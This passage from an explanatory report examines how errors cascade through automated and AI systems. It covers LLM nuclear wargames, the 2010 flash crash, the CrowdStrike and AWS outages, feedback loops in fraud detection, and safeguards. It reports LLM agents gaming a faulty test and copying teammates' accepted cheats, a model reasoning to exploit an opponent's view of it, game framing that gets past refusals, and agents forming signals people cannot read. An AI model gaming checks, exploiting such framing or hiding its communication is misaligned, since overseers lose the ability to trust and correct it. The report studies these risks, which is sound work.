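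The experiment is unusually relevant to mistaken attacks because its rules included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The player who had the accident knew about it, but the opponent saw only the result. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases the player had chosen a less severe action that an accident escalated. Some players also tried to take advantage of their accidents. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this.

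Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in a limited area, appeared in 95 per cent of games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. No player in any game used any of the eight options for making a concession.

The game's rules help explain these results. Each turn, the player who chose the more forceful action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made concessions would therefore tend to lose territory. In terms of the earlier calculation, the rules rewarded a k above 1. But they didn't require it, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played a full 40-turn game without going beyond nuclear threats and alerts.

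GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. Still, anyone who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

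### A single question instead of a long game

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to threaten or use force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

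Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because this one counts single decisions, while Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 27 per cent of such games would include it. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, so differences in the rules, scenarios and models must account for the rest.

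Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once couldn't know that the answer might change. The researchers had no human answers to compare these with, so they couldn't say whether experts would have been more consistent or less willing to make threats.

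### Do the games predict anything?

Critics of these experiments can point out that nobody dies in a game. Rivera and colleagues cite research that found older wargames with heavy computer automation were also more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because players didn't feel how serious their decisions were. In *Playing the Adversary*, a report on a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, Wolfe (2026) notes that researchers have studied AI as a planning aid far more than they have studied whether it can realistically simulate an adversary.

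This objection is weaker for a model than for a human player, because a model may receive much the same text in a game as in a war, while a general knows which one is happening. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. On the other hand, presenting a decision as a game can lead models to make choices they would otherwise refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

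Touchent's results also show how much the prompt's wording matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, and the prompt told them that their leaders expected to win. When the two sides were even, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. That rose to 93 per cent when the prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, and was 37 per cent when the prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese instead. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

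Such swings make it hard to call a model generally aggressive or peaceful. They are poor evidence that AI advisers would push leaders towards war, but they give commanders reason to worry, because an officer who writes a hurried request during a crisis won't know which phrase has changed the advice. The advice also varied by country. Jensen and colleagues found that the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

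### Why most incidents stop

A more basic objection is that human leaders often absorb an attack without retaliating. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded an investigation but didn't fire back, so k in the calculation was close to zero.

India took two days to explain publicly what had happened, and Pakistan's restraint lasted longer than that. An automated system that had to respond within minutes would have acted without the explanation. Pakistan was also dealing with only one missile, in peacetime. Restraint would be much harder after several unexplained strikes in one afternoon, during a crisis in which both sides expected an attack. This argument holds only if governments let machines retaliate or rush their own decisions to keep up with machines,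 and Pakistan's restraint shows that governments can choose not to.

AI might also prevent wars by giving leaders better information. A good classifier could recognise the cargo plane before anyone fired, and a quick analysis of radar records could help convince the other side that a strike was a mistake. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI could improve crisis management. But experts at RAND workshops worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable system, corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs. The Chinese ship incident suggests that false information can also come from a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question, even without an adversary.

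Accurate information helps only if it changes what the decision-maker expects. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. Gemini still predicted only another threat, but GPT-5.2 attacked that turn and the game ended.

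## How a small error spreads through connected systems

A mistaken attack leads to a war only if other people or machines respond in ways that make things worse. Errors in markets, hospitals and power grids also spread only if something passes them on. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of how this happens in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

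Perrow argued that systems are prone to large accidents when they combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In tight coupling, parts are linked so closely that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Other readings made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor overheated before they could work out what was wrong.

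Complex interactions and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. A university has complex interactions, but a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled, since water arrives at once when a gate opens, but engineers can follow the whole sequence. Perrow saw a dilemma in systems with both, because tight coupling calls for fixed procedures that staff carry out immediately, while complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow also warned that backup equipment adds parts, which creates new ways for parts to interfere with each other.

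Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no scale for either condition, so it's easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has collapsed. Researchers at Berkeley also found that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control staff ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents.

### The reproduction number

Coupling can at least be expressed as a number. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. The first failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total is

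1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This is the sum that described retaliation between two countries, with failures in place of units of force.

| R | Average number of failures in all |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

A small increase in coupling enlarges cascades far more when R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is already close to 1. Suppose that every component in a system supplies 20 others, and that each of those has a 4.5 per cent chance of failing when its supplier fails. R is then 20 × 0.045, or 0.9, and the average cascade is 10 failures. If managers remove some spare capacity to save money and the chance rises to 4.95 per cent, R becomes 0.99 and the average cascade grows to 100 failures. If the chance had started at 2.5 per cent, the same increase of 0.45 percentage points would have raised the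 average only from 2 failures to 2.4.

If each failure causes exactly one more on average, the average size of a cascade has no limit. If each causes more than one, a cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until no components are left to fail or someone stops it.

Even when the average, R, is below 1, cascades vary widely in size. If R is 0.9 and further failures occur at random and independently, about 41 per cent of first failures cause no others. More than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but about 2 per cent reach 100 or more. An operator could therefore see dozens of harmless faults and conclude that the system is robust.

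The formula is accurate only if every component is equally dangerous, the supply of components is endless, and R stays constant. Real systems break these conditions. If 999 components cause no further failures and one causes 500, the average, R, is 0.5, and the formula predicts two failures in all. The true total is 501 if the exception fails first and one if any other component does. R can also rise as the surviving parts take on extra load, or fall as staff respond, so an estimate from a quiet month may be too low when the system is under strain.

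### Automated traders on 6 May 2010

During the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, R changed within minutes. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day in a report that September, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

By 2.30 p.m. in New York, selling had already pushed the Dow Jones share index down about 2.5 per cent, according to a summary from DSSResources. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the value of the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

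At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares, which moved some of the selling pressure into the stock market. About ten minutes later, the high-frequency traders began selling heavily to reduce their holdings (The Economist, *What caused the flash crash*, 2010). That raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

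Between 2.41 and 2.44 the price of the futures fell about 3 per cent. High-frequency programs then rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators, who called this a "hot potato" effect. Volume was high, but there was little real buying.

A rough calculation shows why the fund's rule was risky. If each contract the fund sells changes hands v times in the next minute, the program sells 0.09v more contracts in response, so R for this loop is 0.09v. If v is 3, R is 0.27 and the effect fades. If v is 12, R is 1.08, and the program's own sales are enough to make its selling speed up.

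By 28 seconds past 2.45, buyers had orders in place for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

Individual shares and funds kept falling for longer. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and the crash triggered those orders when few people were buying. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 prices. By 3.08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

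Kirilenko and colleagues studied every regular E-mini trade during market hours on that day and the three before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. The market ran out of capacity to absorb sales. The traders who usually act as intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts in total, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

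Analysts have disagreed about how much the fund was to blame. The data company Nanex claimed that the program never placed orders to execute immediately at the best available price, but a later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of its orders were of that type. The choice of program seems to have mattered. The regulators noted that the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that considered price. This time, the sale took 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

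### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

Many systems can also fail together without passing errors to each other. In a common-mode failure, the fault is in something they share, such as a component, a model or a data source.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that the update affected more than 8.5 million machines.

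CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. The update's rules for recognising attacks could compare 21 fields with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied data for only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed to read it. The July update included a rule that required a particular value there. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it went past the end of its list in memory and crashed the whole computer.

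CrowdStrike had a program, the Content Validator, to catch faulty updates. SC Media reports that the validator was based on the same wrong assumption as the update, that there would be 21 inputs. Nobody had tested a rule that required a specific value in the last field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already installed it crashed each time they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

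One crashed laptop did not make the next one crash, so R between computers was roughly zero, and calculating it would not have revealed the danger. The danger depended on how many machines received the same file before anyone noticed the fault.

Shared faults also make backups much less useful. Suppose a hospital has two computers for the same job, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If a tenth of the failures come from something the computers share, such as their security software, both fail about once in 10,000 days, and adding a third computer with the same software would hardly help.

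A common-mode failure can then start ordinary cascades. SANS's *NewsBites* (2024) describes disruption to travel and commerce around the world. A field that someone had miscounted months earlier led Delta Air Lines to cancel about 7,000 flights over several days, partly because the airline lost track of where its crews were.

### The automation that erased an address

On the night of 19 October 2025, software that Amazon had built to keep its DynamoDB database available made the database unreachable. DynamoDB is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Many of AWS's own services also depend on DynamoDB.

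Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which converts a name into numerical addresses. AWS changes these addresses constantly to spread traffic among its machines, so it automated the work. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in different places, so that if one breaks down, the others can continue.

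AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It began to apply the plan but met unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was no longer correct, and it did not check again.
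4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan that had just come into use, which left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.
5. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to make the repair by hand.

Each program did roughly what its designers intended, and the fault arose from the timing between them. The fault also fits Perrow's warning about backups, because the race could not have happened with only one Enactor.

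The trouble then spread through services that depended on DynamoDB or on one another. All times are Pacific.

| When | What customers lost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. to 2.40 a.m. | Access to DynamoDB | The main address was empty. |
| 11.48 p.m. to 5.28 a.m. | New virtual servers | A management program needed DynamoDB to keep track of AWS's physical machines. |
| 5.28 to 10.36 a.m. | Working networks on some new servers | A backlog of network settings had built up. |
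| 5.30 a.m. to 2.09 p.m. | Reliable connections through some load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks failed on servers that were still waiting for their settings. |

Engineers had restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2.20 p.m. About 12 of its 14½ hours came after they had fixed the original fault.

The first delay came from what AWS calls "congestive collapse". The management program holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and must renew it every few minutes. The leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable, and when DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all.

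Suppose, for illustration, that the program can process 1,000 leases a minute and that an attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 5,000 in time, but in a queue of 50,000 most attempts expire before the program reaches them and go to the back, so it can stay busy without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program at 4.14 a.m.

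A safety feature prolonged the last stage. The load balancers' health checks, which were meant to remove broken servers, marked healthy servers as failed when their network settings hadn't arrived. Those servers passed once the settings arrived, but the results sometimes switched back and forth. The extra work slowed the checks, and the automation then took whole groups of servers out of use. At 9.36 a.m. engineers turned that automation off, which returned the healthy servers to service.

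The fault occurred in Virginia, but it also affected customers far away through dependencies they didn't expect. Users around the world couldn't log in to Redshift, an AWS data service, with certain credentials, because a defect made every region depend on a service in Virginia. AWS's customer-support site switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a supporting system returned incorrect data. The site's designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return incorrect data. The outage also severely disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

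Much of AWS kept running, however. Virtual servers started before the fault stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

### Decisions that distort later data

An error can also persist through the data it produces. In the opening example, losing funding made the mountain valley's patients more expensive to treat, and the next year's data then seemed to justify the decision.

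Fraud detection can produce a similar loop even if nothing in the district changes. Suppose 5 per cent of benefit claims in each of two districts, A and B, contain an error. An authority can check 1,000 claims a year, and because of an old prejudice it checks 600 in A and 400 in B. It finds 30 errors in A and 20 in B. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to the errors it found, A gets 600 again. The same split recurs every year, and the figures appear to confirm the prejudice.

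If the authority concentrates more strongly on the apparent trouble spot, the gap widens. Say it divides the checks in proportion to the square of the errors found:

| Year | Share of checks in A | Errors found in A | Errors found in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 69% | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 84% | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 96% | 48 | 2 |

Dividing the errors by the number of checks gives 5 per cent in both districts every year. The loop continues only because the authority counts errors without adjusting for how many checks it made in each district. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes the same problem in predictive policing, where more patrols find more crime and the findings go back into the model. Manheim adds that such loops are especially hard to recognise when several systems interact, because nobody can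 be sure which results a system has partly caused.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a hypothetical scenario in which such a loop spreads across a whole welfare state. They know of no welfare system that uses interacting AI agents in this way.

In the scenario, government agents assess claims, make payments and look for fraud, while citizens' own agents apply on their behalf. It unfolds in stages:

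1. An agent rates a claimant as high risk, using details such as a postcode that partly stand in for ethnicity or poverty.
2. Other agencies receive the rating without the data or the reasoning behind it, and treat it as a fact about the person.
3. Their agents use similar data and methods, so they reach similar conclusions. Each agreement looks like independent confirmation.
4. The agencies send more investigators to people with high ratings and give others easier access to services.
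5. The extra investigations uncover more errors among those people, which seems to prove that the ratings were right.

The third stage is like relying on two sensors that share a source of false alarms. Ten agencies that trained similar models on the same database have little more evidence than one agency would, because their models are likely to make the same errors.

Darius and colleagues base the scenario on a real Dutch system called SyRI, which combined government records to look for welfare and tax fraud. Authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk ratings to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned. A Dutch court stopped its use in 2020. SyRI was separate from the childcare benefits scandal, though both involved hidden risk scores. The SyRI case supports the early stages of the scenario fairly well. The later stages, in which agencies' AI agents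 turn a rating into a permanent social rank, are extrapolated from laboratory work on how artificial agents form shared norms.

Human supervisors in the scenario also have little power to interrupt the loop. They have heavy workloads and are under pressure to cut costs, so they tend to trust the ratings. Claimants who learn how the system works may withhold information to protect themselves, and the government's agents may then treat the gaps as suspicious.

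### What AI agents add

The market crash, the CrowdStrike failure and the AWS outage involved no misaligned AI, and none of them depended on a neural network. The fund's program followed a fixed rule, CrowdStrike's engineers miscounted the inputs, and AWS's programs acted in an unlucky order. The fund's rule ignored price, which makes it look a little like an incomplete objective, but the program did exactly what its users had chosen.

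Several features of these cases would still carry over to AI systems. AI agents can act on each other's outputs faster than people can follow. Thousands of organisations may use the same few models, so a flaw in one model could appear everywhere at once, as the flaw in CrowdStrike's file did. Testing each agent alone would miss faults that arise between them, as it would have with the Enactors. Darius and colleagues make this last point about AI, citing experiments in which researchers could not predict a group's behaviour by combining the results for its individual members.

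Language-model agents can also spread errors in a way the older programs could not, by reading and imitating each other's work, including the parts that break the rules.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this channel in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents got programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to tailor code to the tests and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

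Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record that showed each member's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents that were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that weren't given it.

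Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. If all 15 teammates of a cheating agent opened the record, about 14 of them would cheat in the next round, on average. R would be far above 1, and the cheating would stop spreading only because no honest members were left.

A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

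| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models resist bad examples in general. Vaid cites another study from 2026 in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

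Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 still cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

Two explanations fit these results, and both may be true. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters. Any cheat, accepted or not, also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. If permission is the main cause, accurate labels would solve most of the problem, but if the method matters more, someone would have to remove rejected cheats from the record altogether, which Vaid did not test.

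The habit partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent.

#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks to see how far a cheat could spread. Each contained 256 agents, and every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 could either cheat or submit honest code.

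On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

These figures don't prove that one bad agent corrupted a third of the network. Only six of the 191 agents, about 3 per cent, could see the planted cheater's code at first, so most of the 11 per cent must have started cheating for another reason. Vaid found a likely reason in a follow-up experiment with teams of seven. None of the agents with an empty record cheated on this kind of task, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest teammates fail. The experiments that changed only the record are therefore better evidence of contagion than the networks, where neighbours may have cheated for the same reason rather than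 by copying each other.

On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Planting a cheater did not lead others to cheat, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others early. On the first problem, the cheating rate was 12 per cent with warnings about the faulty test and 30 per cent without them. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

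Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. An agent that rations hospital places would rarely face a choice between honesty and passing an impossible check. Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs in a system that automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library. Agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents also seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board, but they may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

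### A power grid run by agents

Faults in shared software code are easier to repair than a national blackout. In their other scenario, Darius and colleagues imagine a future electricity grid in which AI agents run household batteries and appliances, trade power for groups of homes, forecast demand and manage flows between countries. Parts of this scenario draw on present markets.

One danger is herding. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity contracts, which raises the price slightly. Agents that follow trends see the rise and buy as well. Industry news reports the rise, and agents that read the news buy more. The price can then collapse as suddenly as prices did in the 2010 crash. Darius and colleagues expect agents that bet against price bubbles to dampen some of the swings, but they think even brief herding could do harm.

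They also worry that agents learning to cooperate can develop their own signals, which carry information efficiently but which people can't understand. In one grid experiment they cite, agents communicated 30 to 40 per cent less while maintaining or improving voltage stability. Such signals may stop working when conditions change, and engineers who can't read them would struggle to find the fault. An attacker who learned them could send false ones.

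An error can lead more directly to a physical failure if the agents control equipment, whereas a price bubble doesn't cause a blackout by itself. One home battery charging at 3 kilowatts has no noticeable effect on the grid. But suppose that a million homes have these batteries, and that their agents use the same model. One forecast of cheap power could make them all start charging within seconds of each other. Together they would draw 3,000 megawatts, about as much as the fast reserve that grid operators in continental Europe keep for sudden losses.

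Manheim calls this kind of failure "accidental steering". In the simplest model, each agent's measure matches its real goal up to a certain point, after which further gains in the measure do harm. No agent can reach that point alone, but together they pass it. In the example, every household agent saves its owner money, and nobody wants a blackout.

Grids are also unusually good at absorbing errors. Operators generally run them so that losing any one line or power station won't overload the rest. For a single fault of that kind, R is close to zero, and customers don't notice most line failures. Serious blackouts usually need several things to go wrong at once. Darius and colleagues note that Italy's 2003 power failure damaged communications that the grid needed, which made the failure worse.

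Famous cascades are a poor guide to how often small errors become large ones. But the grid's protection depends on knowing what counts as a single fault. Operators can plan for the loss of their largest power station because they know how big it is. To plan for a million batteries all switching on together, they would first have to know that the batteries shared one forecasting model.

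## What can stop the spread

A cascade stops when any one of its links breaks. A safeguard can limit how bad the first decision is, catch it before anyone acts, slow the responses to it, or reduce the number of people and machines that one fault reaches. Most of these safeguards help even when the AI's objective is incomplete, an advantage over revising the proxy as conditions change, which requires information that few institutions have.

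### A guaranteed minimum for district B

An allocator pushes any value missing from its objective down to the lowest level allowed, so one remedy is to raise that level. In the two-district example, a year of healthy life costs 1 in A and 2 in B, and the total-benefit rule left B with nothing. If the authority guarantees B at least 20 years, those years cost 40 of the budget of 100, and the remaining 60 buys 60 years in A, for a total of 80.

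In general, a minimum of m years for B leaves A with 100 − 2m, so the total is 100 − m. A minimum of 25 matches the split under proportional fairness, and a minimum of 33.3 matches the split under max-min fairness. Officials who disagree about formulas can therefore bargain over one number, the minimum years for B. A guarantee also interrupts the loop that made the mountain valley more and more expensive to treat.

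The allocator still has no reason to give B more than the minimum. If the budget doubles to 200, A gets 160 years and B stays at 20. If it halves to 50, B's guarantee takes 40 and A gets only 10 years. If the budget falls below 40, the authority can't keep the guarantee. It could instead guarantee B a quarter of the total benefit, which also gives (60, 20) at first but changes to (120, 40) if the budget doubles and (30, 10) if it halves. Neither version protects everyone in B. An allocator that has to provide 20 years there will choose the patients who are cheapest to treat, and those who need an interpreter may still get nothing.

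### The right to appeal

Appeals come later in the cascade, after a wrong decision but before it causes lasting harm. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people contest some decisions that a machine makes alone and ask for a person to intervene. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime in this area relies on some form of human oversight.

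Appeals have had mixed results. Legal challenges ended Robodebt, but only after the government had made hundreds of thousands of unlawful claims. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the highest administrative court at first sided with the tax authority. An appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but a judge who applies the same bad rule will reach the same result. For example, an appeal by a patient from the valley would confirm that treatment there costs €5,000.

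Many people also never appeal. Suppose an allocator wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. The other 920 still have no help. But when four in five appeals succeed, the system is probably faulty, and an authority that tracked the results could reopen the 900 uncontested cases.

### When a person checks the machine

Human review is the most common safeguard, and its main weakness is automation bias, or trusting the machine too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Central Command staff may have made an error of omission if they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

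Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants practised on five pictures, then classified ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They could change their answer after the advice, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

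The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. But the study counted every switch, including switches to the right answer. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

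*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a follow-up that separated good advice from bad. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were about the same age and had attended university. The last two rows count only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

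| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include rounds with good and bad advice. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after allowing for differences such as skill in practice. The last row is harder to interpret because it counts anyone who stuck to a first answer out of confidence and, judging by the number of rounds, may also include people who had already agreed with the AI.

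Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study can't prove it because the cadets also knew more about AI and volunteered three years after the public took part. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the label made little difference to the public. Relying on such labels is sensible if they are true, but in the experiment they were unrelated to accuracy, so a supplier who exaggerated its testing might have misled the cadets more than the public.

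As a rough illustration of scale, if these rates applied to the border battery's 10,000 false alarms, reviewers like the public would approve about 1,800 and reviewers like the cadets about 800. Review would remove most of the errors but leave many more than a good second sensor would.

In a randomised trial with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. More accurate automation may not help, because a review of earlier studies, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an experiment recounted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, giving people a risk score to help them judge cases didn't make their decisions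 more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

#### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to examine each target. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would take 500 hours of work, which would require about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts that day. Central Command's civilian-harm team reportedly had one person. More time alone may not be enough, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence that time pressure causes automation bias as mixed.

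The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. Petrov could ask what the ground radars showed. A planner who saw only Maven's entry for the school in Minab would have had nothing to compare it with. Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute, and according to *Trusting the Tool* they can increase over-reliance unless they make the output easy to verify. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer because the person has to do the work the machine was supposed to save.

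Finally, a reviewer must have the authority to say no. If staff have to justify each refusal but not each approval, they will tend to approve. In Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review, the companies instead have an incentive to refuse, because they share in the savings. Kahn and colleagues add that official procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The mistake would then be the institution's, and training soldiers to recognise automation bias would not prevent it.

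### Automatic pauses

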